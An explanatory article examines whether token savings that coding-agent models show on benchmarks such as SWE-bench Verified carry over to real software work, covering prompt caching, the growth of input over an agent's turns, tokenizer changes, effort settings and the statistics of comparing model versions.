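# Do token savings on AI benchmarks carry over to real software engineering by coding agents?

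## What token efficiency means for a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop. It reads files, edits them, runs tests and reads the results until it stops with a message to the user. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of a word. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that an average coding task took an agent about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code.

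At that scale, even a modest percentage saving is worth having. AI companies now often say a new model matches or beats its predecessor's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading) while using fewer tokens. Carry-over is how much of such a saving also appears in real engineering work, without loss of quality. Token efficiency is a ratio, either the result for a given number of tokens or the tokens for a given result, but people differ on which tokens to count and what qualifies as a result.

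### One bug fix, from request to finished change

Before text reaches a model, software on the provider's servers splits it into pieces called tokens and replaces each one with an integer from a fixed vocabulary. The model then predicts one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats, so a 200-token response takes 200 passes (Anthropic, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, 2026). The tokens a model reads are called input tokens, and the ones it writes are called output tokens. An output token costs more than an input token because the model has to generate output one token at a time.

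A coding agent's output includes its visible replies, tool calls and reasoning tokens. Tool calls are short structured requests to open a file or run a command. Reasoning tokens are the text a model writes to work through a problem before and between its actions. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, API users cannot see these tokens but pay for them at the output rate. OpenAI therefore bills a 200-token answer that follows 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning as 2,200 output tokens.

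Bai and colleagues traced one run (a complete attempt at one task) in which an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed a bug in Astropy, a Python astronomy library. The run took 31 turns, where a turn is one call to the model. OpenAI's engineers instead use "turn" for everything that happens between two messages from the user.

The first call in such a run already contains a lot of text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what Codex sends: general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the working environment and, at the end, the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call. For a tool call, the software around the model executes it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back.

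In the Astropy run, the agent spent turn 1 planning, and output made up most of that turn's cost. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* notes that the first call after a new request usually carries most of the reasoning. At turn 10 the agent read a test file and wrote a script to reproduce the bug, and at turn 17 it wrote another script for debugging. It ran the project's tests at turns 23 and 28, deleted its leftover files at turn 28, and summarised the fix at turn 31. The planning and writing turns were expensive because of the model's output, while turns 10, 23 and 28 were expensive because the model had to read file contents or test results as new input. Across all the Sonnet 4.5 runs in the study, only about a third of turns went on editing and debugging the code. Searching and reading took another 30%, and testing about 17%.

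By turn 31, the prompt contains most of the previous 30 turns. To avoid reprocessing all of that text, providers store the work already done and charge a much lower rate for this cached input. The discount applies only where the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one. Bolin describes an early bug in Codex that listed some tools in an inconsistent order, which broke the match and lost the discount. Caching also doesn't make the prompt any shorter. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens for a single call, and when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version.

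The harness is the software that does this sending, executing and trimming. It supplies the prompts and tools, and it controls how much of a long test log the model reads. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that a test of "an agent" is always a test of a harness and a model together. A token count also depends on both, so the same model may use more or fewer tokens in another company's harness.

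Users can influence token use through the effort setting. Anthropic's *Effort*, the documentation for its current models, lists levels from low to max that affect all output tokens, including tool calls. At higher effort, Claude reads more files, runs more tests and checks more before finishing, so the setting changes how much work gets done as well as how long the model reasons. The documentation describes effort as a behavioural signal rather than a strict budget. The default level also differs between models. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high effort and Opus 5.5 to medium, so a customer who switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 and keeps the default setting may see token use fall partly because the default is lower.

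### What "more token-efficient" can claim

The narrowest claim is that a model uses fewer tokens per answer, because its reasoning or its replies are shorter. Anyone can check this by sending two models the same question and counting the tokens. But the count is little help in predicting an agent's total token use, because nobody knows in advance how many calls a task will take.

A claim about tokens per finished task covers every turn of the run, including everything the model had to read. *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, reports input, cached input and output tokens separately and uses published prices to calculate the cost per task. The breakdown matters because a run with a huge total may be fairly cheap if most of it was cached. A low price per token can also be misleading, since the model may need a great many tokens. In one full set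 of runs in 2026 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical command-line jobs such as building the Linux kernel from source, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens. The larger Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. This pattern fits Anthropic's advice to customers that a small model can make so many attempts at hard work that a more expensive model costs less per task, while the small model is better value for routine work.

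"Finished" is a weak word, though. A run also finishes when the agent stops too early. What a software team pays for is an accepted change, one that a maintainer or reviewer would merge into the codebase, and so the claim that matters most to a buyer is a lower cost per accepted change. Suppose that a run costs *c*, that a person's time to review the result costs *r*, and that the reviewer accepts a share *p* of results. If the team throws away each rejected attempt and starts again with the same odds, then on average:

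cost per accepted change = (*c* + *r*) / *p*

Suppose a run costs $2, a review costs $20, and half the changes pass. Each accepted change then costs $44. A new model version that cuts the cost of a run by 30% lowers this to $42.80, a saving of under 3%. If the acceptance rate also falls from 50% to 48.6%, the saving disappears, and at 45% each accepted change costs about $47.60. When review costs almost nothing, as it might for throwaway scripts, the cost per accepted change falls by nearly the full 30%, and the acceptance rate would have to drop to about 35% to cancel the saving.

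Whether token savings carry over is likewise three questions: whether the percentage saving recurs on other tasks, whether the success rate holds there, and whether the total cost of usable software falls. In the invented example, the 30% saving recurs exactly, but the total cost still rises. Most published figures cover the token saving and the success rate on a particular benchmark, and very few cover the total cost. Artificial Analysis, for example, says that its cost per task excludes engineering and supervision. Benchmarks that grade whether a maintainer would merge a change, such as FrontierCode from the coding company Cognition, are recent.

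### SWE-bench Verified and its decline

Much of the research on agents' token use, including the study by Bai and colleagues, uses a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. It consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, each taken from a bug report or request (an "issue") that developers had already resolved on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent receives the issue's text and the code as it stood before the fix, but never sees the tests that will grade its work. Some of those tests fail on the old code and must pass after the agent's change, while others already pass and must still pass afterward. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 from a larger benchmark, SWE-bench, after expert engineers reviewed 1,699 of its problems and removed the unclear or unfair ones.

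The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are real but small. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) reported that 39% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and another 52% less than an hour. The quickest fixes changed five lines of code on average. Nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django.

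In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. Progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. In 59.4% of these problems, the tests or the problem description had serious faults (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). To pass one task, for example, code had to contain a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue.

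These were the hardest problems, so the share does not apply to the whole set. But the roughly 82 faulty tasks alone make up about 16% of the 500, well above the 5 to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or quote details of the problem text word for word on at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identifier. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which tracks scores on the benchmark, now carries the label "Flawed".

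OpenAI's complaint was about scores, but this kind of contamination can also affect token counts. An agent whose model has learned the fix has less need to search the code for the cause, so it may use few tokens on Django but more on a codebase it has never seen. This is a reason to be cautious about token savings on SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI did not measure the effect, so it hasn't been shown to distort them.

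Newer benchmarks are designed to avoid the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which draws on 41 repositories and includes some private material. DeepSWE, from the data company Datacurve, has 113 long tasks that engineers wrote from scratch for 91 open-source repositories in five programming languages. Its hand-written checks test how the finished program behaves.

### How daily work differs

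Even a clean benchmark leaves out much of an engineer's work. Its tasks have to be clear enough to grade, and Brand and Denain point out that this selects for well-written issues with one definite solution. Colleagues make vaguer requests, interrupt, change their minds halfway and ask for additions at the end. The agent sends the model the whole conversation so far with each new message.

Asking a question is often the right response to a vague request. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide to testing coding agents, suggests checking whether the agent asks for clarification instead of guessing. SWE-bench Verified has no user to ask. This makes low-effort savings hard to interpret, because Anthropic says that Claude at lower effort would sooner ask the user for context than spend tokens finding it. When a developer is there to answer, the token bill falls, but the developer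 takes on part of the work, and the bill doesn't include their time.

Benchmark instructions can also reduce the work an agent does. SWE-bench Pro's prompt tells agents that the tests are taken care of and that they don't need to write any. In the talk *DeepSWE*, Datacurve engineer Shi (2026) reported that this single line stopped even strong models from checking their own work during a run. Writing and running tests uses tokens, so a token count taken under that prompt leaves out work that most developers would want done.

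Most engineers also work on private code that no model has seen in training, so an agent has to learn its layout and conventions by reading it. A reviewer then judges the agent's change, in place of a benchmark's hidden tests. Even if the change passes every test, the reviewer may send it back for another round of work for duplicating an existing function or ignoring the way the team writes its code.

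## Why a saving at each step may not be a saving on the whole task

An agent resends the whole conversation with every call, so a shorter reply saves tokens in that call and in every later one. For the same reason, an extra turn uses more tokens than its reply contains. A model that writes shorter replies but takes more turns may therefore use more or fewer tokens on the whole task, and counting tokens per reply isn't enough to determine which.

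### How input grows over a run

Suppose the first call contains *S* tokens. Each turn then adds *g* tokens to the conversation: the model's output plus the result of its tool call. The first call reads *S* tokens, the second *S* + *g*, the third *S* + 2*g*, and the last of *T* turns reads *S* + (*T* − 1)*g*. Adding these up gives:

total input = *T*·*S* + *g*·*T*(*T* − 1)/2

Doubling the number of turns doubles the first part but roughly quadruples the second. Bolin acknowledges that the data Codex sends over a conversation grows quadratically. With caching, the provider's computing work grows only in proportion to the length of the conversation. But the customer still pays a reduced price for every cached token each time the agent sends it, so the second part of the bill still grows with the square of the number of turns.

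In *FlowPlan*, Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran an unmodified Claude Code with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 on 158 SWE-bench Pro problems. It used an average of 3.7 million tokens per problem, of which about 98% were cached input and less than 0.5% were output.

The formula assumes that everything the model writes, including its reasoning, stays in the conversation, which is largely true for current models. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* says that recent Claude models keep earlier reasoning by default, and that this reasoning counts as input when the model rereads it. Codex also sends reasoning back to the model, in encrypted form. The assumption fails when a harness shortens a long history, as Codex does.

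### A worked example

An invented run starts with 20,000 tokens and lasts 40 turns. In each turn the model writes 500 tokens and a tool returns 1,500, so *g* is 2,000. Sending the starting text every turn uses 800,000 input tokens, and resending the growing conversation uses another 1.56 million. The output adds only 20,000, for a total of 2.38 million.

Halving the output to 250 tokens a turn reduces the total to 2.175 million, so a 50% cut in output at each step saves 9% on the whole task. Almost all of that saving comes from shorter input to later calls, since the output itself shrinks by only 10,000 tokens. If the harness dropped each turn's output from the conversation, halving it would save about 0.5%.

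But if the terser model leaves out details it needs later and takes six more turns to finish, the total is 2.74 million tokens, 15% more than in the original run. Two extra turns would still leave a small saving, with a total of 2.36 million, but three would bring the total to 2.45 million and erase it. A few extra turns are enough because later calls read more tokens, with call 41 reading 90,000 compared with 20,000 for the first call.

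### What the same runs cost

The comparison changes when prices are included. The prices assumed here, per million tokens, are $2 for fresh input (input the provider has not already cached), $0.10 for cached input and $10 for output. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gives these rates for GPT-6.2 Sol, and Anthropic charges the same for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| Run | Turns | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Total tokens | Cost | Cost without caching |
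|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 98,000 | 2,262,000 | 20,000 | 2,380,000 | $0.62 | $4.92 |
| Terse | 40 | 88,250 | 2,076,750 | 10,000 | 2,175,000 | $0.48 | $4.43 |
| Terse, six more turns | 46 | 98,750 | 2,632,500 | 11,500 | 2,742,750 | $0.58 | $5.58 |

The 46-turn run uses the most tokens, yet it costs less than the original. The terse model writes 8,500 fewer output tokens, which saves 8.5 cents. Its eight extra turns add about 370,000 cached tokens, but these cost less than 4 cents, and fresh input hardly changes. At these rates, one output token costs as much as a hundred cached ones. In the original run, output makes up less than 1% of the tokens but about a third of the bill.

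That result depends on the size of the discount. Cached input costs a twentieth of the fresh rate here, but a tenth for many other models from both companies. At a tenth, the original run costs $0.85 and the 46-turn run $0.84, which is almost the same. The pricing trend favours long runs, at least for now. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, noted that OpenAI cut the cached price of its top model from $1 to $0.40 per million tokens, a much deeper cut than the one to its other rates.

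The table also leaves out a charge for storing text in the cache. Both companies bill newly cached tokens at 1.25 times the fresh rate. Including this charge raises the three costs to $0.67, $0.53 and $0.63, in the same order as before.

An agent can also use fewer tokens but cost more to run. Sepidband and colleagues tested AgentDiet, which has a second model periodically rewrite the agent's history to shorten it. With Haiku 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, it cut total tokens by 18%. But output rose from about 17,000 to 109,000 tokens per problem, because the second model has to write the shortened versions. At Anthropic's usual price ratios, where output costs five times as much as fresh input and cached input costs a tenth as much, those runs would cost roughly twice as much as the unmodified agent's. A cheaper second model would narrow the gap.

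### When the cache misses

If caching fails throughout, the cost follows the token count, so the 46-turn run is the most expensive of the three, and every run costs roughly eight to ten times as much as it would with caching. Even a single miss can make the 46-turn run more expensive than the original. This happens if the 46-turn run has to reread its whole prompt at the fresh rate once, on its fifth turn or later, and the original run never does.

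An agent can miss the cache by waiting too long between calls. Anthropic's cache lasts five minutes by default, counted from the start of the last call that used it, so it will have expired if the agent waits ten minutes for a test suite. Customers can pay more to extend this to an hour. On recent OpenAI models, the cache lasts at least 30 minutes.

Some attempts to save tokens themselves cause a cache miss. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* warns that on most models each effort level has its own cache, so if a user changes the level partway through a session, the next call rereads the entire history at the full rate. Suppose lowering the effort after turn 20 of the original run halves the output for the remaining 20 turns. The shorter output saves about 6 cents, but the reread costs 11. Lowering the effort before the run starts avoids this charge. Claude Fable 5.1 usually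 keeps its cache when the effort changes, and OpenAI offers a way to keep the cached text when changing effort on GPT-6 and later models.

Summarising a long conversation also means the prompt no longer matches the cached text, so whether it produces a net saving depends on how many turns are left with the shorter prompt.

### How savings compound

A token that enters the conversation at turn 5 of a 40-turn run goes through the model 35 more times. If an agent opens the wrong 10,000-token file at that point, the mistake adds 350,000 tokens of later input. A model that opens the right file first avoids this. Getting an edit right the first time can save even more, because a failed edit leads to a failing test, a diagnosis and another edit, usually late in the run when each call has a long input.

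In one pair of runs from Sepidband and colleagues, two agents fixed the same SWE-bench Pro problem. Unmodified Claude Code made 50 calls and used 2.70 million tokens. The second agent had FlowPlan, a set of tools for planning a change on a graph of the function's logic and then checking the edit against the plan. It made 17 calls and used 0.53 million tokens. Tokens fell by four-fifths and calls by only two-thirds, because the average call was also shorter.

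Both agents had found the right file by their second call, so the saving didn't come from a faster search. The unmodified agent made 27 more calls to look through related tests before its first edit, then spent 21 calls testing and rechecking the result. Across SWE-bench Pro, about two-thirds of the unmodified agent's tokens with Haiku 4.5 came after the first substantive edit.

The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, and the average saving was smaller. On SWE-bench Pro, FlowPlan cut tokens by a little over half with Haiku 4.5 and by about a quarter with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, with no statistically significant change in the share of problems solved. On a set of security fixes where the unmodified Haiku agent needed only about 15 calls, the saving was 26% to 32%. FlowPlan added two or three calls to those runs, and the savings came mostly from shorter prompts. Reducing the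 number of turns saves the most on long tasks, so a saving measured on short benchmark problems could understate what a more direct model would save on longer work.

OpenAI claims in *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) that it trained the model for both success and efficiency, so that the model takes a more direct path through a task. OpenAI also promises fewer retries for the later GPT-6 Astra. If a model does need fewer attempts, it saves whole turns, and each turn avoided saves far more tokens than cutting a few words.

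An agent can also collect the same information in fewer turns by requesting several files at once. If the original run did the same work in 20 turns, each twice as large, it would use 1.18 million tokens, about half as many. Its cost would fall by only 20%, to $0.50, because most of the tokens saved would be cheap cached input. The terse run saved 9% of the tokens but 22% of the money, so the percentage of tokens saved is a poor guide to the percentage of money saved.

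The number of calls also appears to affect cost in measurements of live sessions. *Expensively Quadratic*, from exe.dev, a company with its own coding agent, describes an ordinary feature request that cost $12.93, with cached input making up 87% of the total by the end. Conversations of the same length varied widely in cost, partly because some took many more calls. These figures use prices for Claude Opus 4.5, which charges a tenth of the fresh rate for cached input, so cached input's share would be lower on models with a deeper discount.

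The harness can prevent batching. Some agents do not return tool results above a certain size. exe.dev calls this a mistake, because the agent will read the whole file anyway and may need five calls to do it. Codex has a default limit of 10,000 tokens, but the model can request a different one. A limit makes sense for a test log full of repeated warnings, which would otherwise stay in the conversation for the rest of the run, but less so for a source file that the agent has to understand.

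### How savings reverse

Skipping a file is the easiest way to use fewer tokens in a turn, and it is sometimes right. But an agent that hasn't read a function has to guess how it behaves, and it may not find out that it guessed wrong until a test fails. exe.dev compares working for long stretches without feedback to dead reckoning, which is navigating without checking one's position. Each skipped call also removes a chance to notice an error. In the worked example, one bad guess that took three turns to repair would cancel the terse model's entire token saving, but not its saving in money.

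Losing a detail has a similar effect. If a short reply or a summary omits why the agent rejected an approach, the agent may try that approach again. A bug in Claude Code that discarded the model's earlier reasoning created this kind of risk.

*SWE-Effi* (Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which the model with shorter replies used far more tokens in total. The study ran the same harness, SWE-agent, with different models on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote about 135 tokens per call but made 181 calls per problem on average, while Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote over 1,100 tokens per call and made about 36 calls. GPT-4o-mini produced less output in total, 24,400 tokens against 41,000, but it read 8.1 million tokens of input per problem, about 18 times as many as Qwen3-32B. It solved 10% of the problems, compared with 28% for Qwen3-32B.

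These models differ in much more than the length of their replies, and both are old and weak by current standards, so the comparison can't show that brevity caused the extra calls. But it does show that tokens per call can be a very misleading measure. Much of the excess came from failed attempts. With GPT-4o-mini, a failed attempt used more than four times the resources of a successful one, as the agent kept working on problems it could not solve.

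Stopping early can give the largest saving in tokens and still raise the cost of the whole task. Suppose the original 40-turn run had stopped after 30 turns, without testing its change, and so used 38% fewer tokens. If a second session then needs 20 turns to work out where the first left off and finish the job, the two sessions together use 4% fewer tokens than the original run but cost 18% more. They cost more because the second session has to load its context afresh and the model writes more in 50 turns than in 40.

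### Counting with a different tokenizer

Token counts can also change when the work stays the same. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4.7 with a new tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*, the same input can produce roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the content. The price per token stayed the same as for Opus 4.6.

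If a new tokenizer uses 30% more tokens for every text, *S* and *g* both rise by 30%, and so does the total. The increase doesn't compound, but it can easily hide a real saving. With that tokenizer, the terse run in the example would use 2.83 million tokens, 19% more than the original run used with the old tokenizer, even though the model in the terse run writes half as much text. Conversely, a tokenizer that fits more text into each token would make a model look more efficient without any change in its behaviour.

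Outside measurements suggest that coding falls near the top of Anthropic's range or beyond it. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* reports that tests by the developer Abhishek Ray found 1.325 times as many tokens on average for real Claude Code content and 1.47 times as many for technical documentation. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Fable 5 uses the same tokenizer as Opus 4.7, so a comparison of token counts between Fable 5 and any Claude model older than Opus 4.7 includes a difference of roughly 30% that comes only from the tokenizer.

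Anthropic also said that Opus 4.7 thinks more at higher effort levels, particularly in the later turns of an agent's run, but reported better token use at every effort level on an internal coding test. In that test, the model worked alone from a single prompt. Anthropic warned that interactive coding might differ and advised customers to measure token use on their own traffic.

Summerville, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, compared costs on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. When customers moved from Opus 4.6 to 4.7, their costs rose by 12% to 27%, except for short prompts. Much of this usage was agentic coding, so the gain on Anthropic's test did not lead to lower bills. However, this isn't a clean test of whether the gain carries over, because customers may have given the new model harder work or run it at a higher effort setting. Anthropic raised the default effort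 in Claude Code on the day it released Opus 4.7.

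## How evaluators compare the token use of two model versions

Comparing two versions of a model on the same benchmark with both set to "high" effort can mislead, because the company decides for each model how much work "high" stands for. Anthropic warns that Claude Sonnet 5.5 does a different amount of thinking at a given level than Sonnet 5, and tells customers to test every level again instead of keeping their old setting. OpenAI advised customers moving to GPT-5.6 to start from their current level and also try the one below. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that OpenAI doesn't publish a token budget for each level, so outsiders can't correct for the difference between its models by matching budgets.

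A fair comparison for an old model at "high" effort may be a new model at "medium" or even "low". According to Anthropic, a leading model at low or medium effort often outperforms an older one at high or maximum.

### Comparing at a matched score

A better method is to run each version at several effort settings and record its score and tokens per task at each one. Evaluators can then compare how many tokens the two versions need to reach the same score, which is called a matched-score comparison. The figures below are invented.

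| Effort setting | Old version: tokens per task | Old version: tasks solved | New version: tokens per task | New version: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6 million | 46% | 0.5 million | 46% |
| Medium | 1.0 million | 54% | 0.7 million | 50% |
| High | 1.6 million | 60% | 0.9 million | 54% |
| Max | 3.0 million | 63% | 1.5 million | 60% |

With both versions at "high", the new one uses 44% fewer tokens, but its score is six percentage points lower. A fairer comparison is with the old version at "medium", which solves 54% of tasks, the same as the new version at "high". The new version then uses only 10% fewer tokens. The saving is 17% when both versions score 46%, and 6% when both score 60%. If the company had labelled the new model's "max" setting "high", the comparison at "high" would have shown a 6% saving and no loss of score.

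A buyer who can choose either version at any setting can use the Pareto frontier, which excludes any option if another scores at least as high with fewer tokens. In the table, the frontier contains all four settings of the new version, plus the old version at "max", the only option that solves 63% of the tasks.

Scores rarely match this neatly, so evaluators can draw straight lines between neighbouring points. Kapoor and colleagues justify this on the grounds that a user can choose between two options at random for each task. Running the new version at "high" on half the tasks and "max" on the rest would solve 57% of them, using an average of 1.2 million tokens. The old version, with tasks split between "medium" and "high", would need 1.3 million for the same score.

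Engineers who compare video formats face the same problem with file size and picture quality. They use a method called the Bjøntegaard delta, which averages the gap between two curves over the range that both cover. *SineLoRAΔ* (2025), a paper on compressing language models, suggests using this method for language models too. Averaging the table's token counts over scores from 46% to 60% gives a saving of about 10%, but this average doesn't show that the saving shrinks as the score rises.

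The comparison also depends on how accuracy changes with the amount of reasoning. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (2026) found that additional reasoning brought diminishing gains in accuracy. Accuracy levelled off quickly on a set of school mathematics problems, while competition problems needed far more reasoning. Where accuracy has levelled off, a model can use much less reasoning without scoring lower. The old version might therefore have saved just as many tokens at a lower reasoning setting, but comparing the two versions only at "high" would not show this.

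More effort can even lower the score. Kapoor and colleagues found no gain from higher effort in 21 of 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, though the models they tested are now old. In *Parthenon Law* (2026), a study of legal work by agents, GPT-5.5's score rose from "medium" to "high" and then fell at "xhigh". That test had only ten tasks, so chance may explain the drop. Anthropic says that the current Claude Fable 5.2 gets most of the gain by "high" and improves unevenly above it.

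Evaluators have to run both model versions in the same harness. *Pairing Matters* (2026) tested small models in several harnesses and found that token use per solved task ranged from 1.1 million to 87.8 million across the model-harness pairings.

In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) recalculated the cost of 333 published agent runs from their token logs. The typical published figure was right, but one was 11.7 times too high, apparently because the software had counted cached tokens twice. The published costs of some OpenAI o3 runs were five times too high because they were based on an old price list. Calculating both versions' costs from token counts, using prices from the same date, avoids these errors.

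Some benchmarks now publish the data needed for this comparison. CursorBench, from the code editor company Cursor, runs each model at several effort levels and reports cost, tokens and steps per task, according to Epoch AI. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* also treats each effort level as a separate entry.

### SWE-Effi and the cost of failure

Evaluators can also combine success and resource use in a single score. SWE-Effi (Fan and colleagues, September 2025) scores an agent's success under limits of 2 million tokens, $1, 30 minutes of the model's time and 30 minutes of the harness's own computing time, which includes running tests.

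The token score is calculated from a curve of the share of problems the agent has solved within each budget from zero to 2 million tokens. The score is the area under that curve as a fraction of the maximum, so a problem solved with 500,000 tokens counts as three-quarters of a success, and one that takes more than 2 million counts as zero. The other scores work the same way.

The full study tested five harnesses with three models on the same 50 problems. With Qwen3-32B, the results were:

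| Harness | Problems solved | Token score | Money score | Model-time score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 48% | 46.7% | 47.1% | 29.9% |
| AutoCodeRover | 38% | 37.1% | 37.0% | 33.1% |
| OpenHands | 34% | 22.7% | 26.3% | 30.7% |
| SWE-agent | 28% | 21.8% | 21.7% | 19.7% |
| Agentless-Mini | 28% | 27.5% | 27.3% | 27.2% |

Agentless follows a fixed sequence of steps instead of letting the model choose the next one. It solved the most problems and did best on tokens and money. But it called the model about 83 times per problem to produce many candidate fixes and tests, and it ranked third on model time. OpenHands came third on problems solved but ranked below Agentless-Mini on tokens and money, because Agentless-Mini makes only two calls. These differences are small. Each problem is worth two percentage points, so OpenHands's six-point lead over Agentless-Mini in problems solved amounts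 to only three problems.

Fan and colleagues call the growth of input over a run the "token snowball". They add that stale text may distract the model, so it needs more calls, which lengthen the prompt further. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

SWE-Effi also describes "expensive failures". In 14 of the 15 combinations of harness and model, the average failed attempt used more tokens than the average successful one. It used about 13 times as many for AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o-mini, but only 1.4 times as many for SWE-agent with Qwen3-32B. Part of the gap arises because agents take longer on hard problems and fail them more often. Srinivasan and Menzies found that the hardest tasks in a small SWE-bench set cost 1.69 times as much per attempt as those of medium difficulty. The stopping rule also inflated one of SWE-Effi's most extreme results. SWE-agent could spend up to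 $1 on each problem, so the very cheap GPT-4o-mini could run much longer than the other models before reaching the limit.

Customers also pay for the tokens an agent uses on failed tasks, so a comparison has to count them. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) notes that nobody gets a refund when an agent runs for hours and fails. Suppose two versions each solve 50 of 100 tasks. The old version uses 1 million tokens per success and 2 million per failure, for a total of 150 million. The new one uses 0.8 million per success and 3 million per failure, for a total of 190 million. The new version therefore uses 20% fewer tokens on the successes but 27% more across all 100 tasks.

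Leaving out failures also changes which tasks are compared. If a new version stops solving the hardest tasks, the ones it still solves are easier and use fewer tokens on average, even if it works exactly as before on each of them. The choice of tasks doesn't always affect the ranking, though. Bai and colleagues found that models ranked in roughly the same order by token use on the tasks they all solved as on the tasks they all failed.

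SWE-Effi's own token score doesn't fully account for failures, because an unsolved problem scores zero whether the agent gave up after 50,000 tokens or used 8 million. Dividing all tokens by the number of solved tasks includes the tokens spent on failures, but this measure can improve just because an agent gives up sooner. If an old version solves 60 of 100 tasks with 175 million tokens, it uses 2.9 million per solved task. A new version that quickly abandons hard tasks might solve 50 with 50 million, or 1 million each. Tokens per solved task fall by two-thirds, but the new version solves ten fewer tasks. *Agent Capsules* (2026), which describes a system for cutting the tokens used by teams of agents, addresses this by setting a minimum quality. Even a 75% saving counts as zero if quality falls below that minimum.

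### How many tasks and runs a comparison needs

The same model at the same setting can take different steps each time it attempts a task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The spread persisted even with the models' temperature, which controls random choice, set to zero. An improvement of two or three points in a single run may therefore be due to chance.

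Token counts are also heavily skewed, with a few long runs making up much of the total. Suppose an old version uses 0.2, 0.4 and 6 million tokens on three tasks, and a new one uses 0.1, 0.2 and 6.6 million. The median falls by half, but the total rises by about 5%. A careful comparison gives both the median, which describes a typical task, and the total, which determines the bill.

Evaluators can remove much of the noise by pairing, which means running both versions on the same tasks and comparing their token counts task by task. Without pairing, the large differences in size between tasks would hide a modest saving. Taking the logarithm of each token count also helps, because a 10% saving then produces the same difference on a short task as on a long one.

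Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for paired comparisons:

tasks needed = (2.8 × *s* / *d*)²

Here *d* is the true average difference between the versions, and *s* is the standard deviation of the per-task differences. The 2.8 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power).

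Suppose the logarithm of an agent's token count varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5. About two-thirds of runs then use between 0.6 and 1.65 times the typical number of tokens. If evaluators run each version once per task, the difference between the two logarithms has a standard deviation of 0.71. A 10% saving lowers the logarithm by 0.105, so evaluators need about 350 tasks to detect it. They need only about 9 to detect a 50% saving, which lowers the logarithm by 0.69.

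Evaluators can use fewer tasks if they run each one several times. With five runs per version on each task, about 70 tasks would be enough to detect the 10% saving, for the same total number of runs. But this assumes that the percentage saving is the same on every task. If the saving varies, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the logarithm of the token ratio between versions, evaluators need at least about 64 tasks, however many times they run each one.

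A change in the success rate is much harder to detect, because each run gives only a pass or a fail. Detecting a fall from 50% to 47% takes about 4,400 independent runs per version, or roughly nine passes through SWE-bench Verified. Pairing helps here too, since two good models tend to solve many of the same problems. Across 40 comparisons of language models on public question sets, Kotawala found that the unpaired method typically needed 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. If pairing helped as much with coding agents, the comparison would still need about 2,000 tasks, four times as many as SWE-bench Verified contains.

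A test that is large enough to establish a token saving can therefore be far too small to show whether quality changed. With the 350 tasks needed to detect a 10% token saving, evaluators could reliably detect a fall in a success rate near 50% only if it were at least about ten points, or about seven if they pair the results by task.

### Why "no regression detected" is weak evidence

A small test can easily miss a real drop in success rate. An evaluator might therefore report that a new version uses 30% fewer tokens with no statistically significant drop in success rate, even if its true success rate is lower.

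Srinivasan and Menzies calculated how large a difference between two agents must be to be detectable on a version of SWE-bench Verified reduced to 48 tasks. The usual paired test counts only the tasks where one agent succeeds and the other fails. If there are five such tasks and all favour the same agent, chance would produce a result that lopsided about 6% of the time, which is not significant by the usual standard. With six, the probability falls to 3%. So even in the best case, the agents must differ by six tasks out of 48, or 12.5 percentage points, for the result to be significant. In practice, each agent solves some tasks that the other doesn't, and the gap has to be about 21 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

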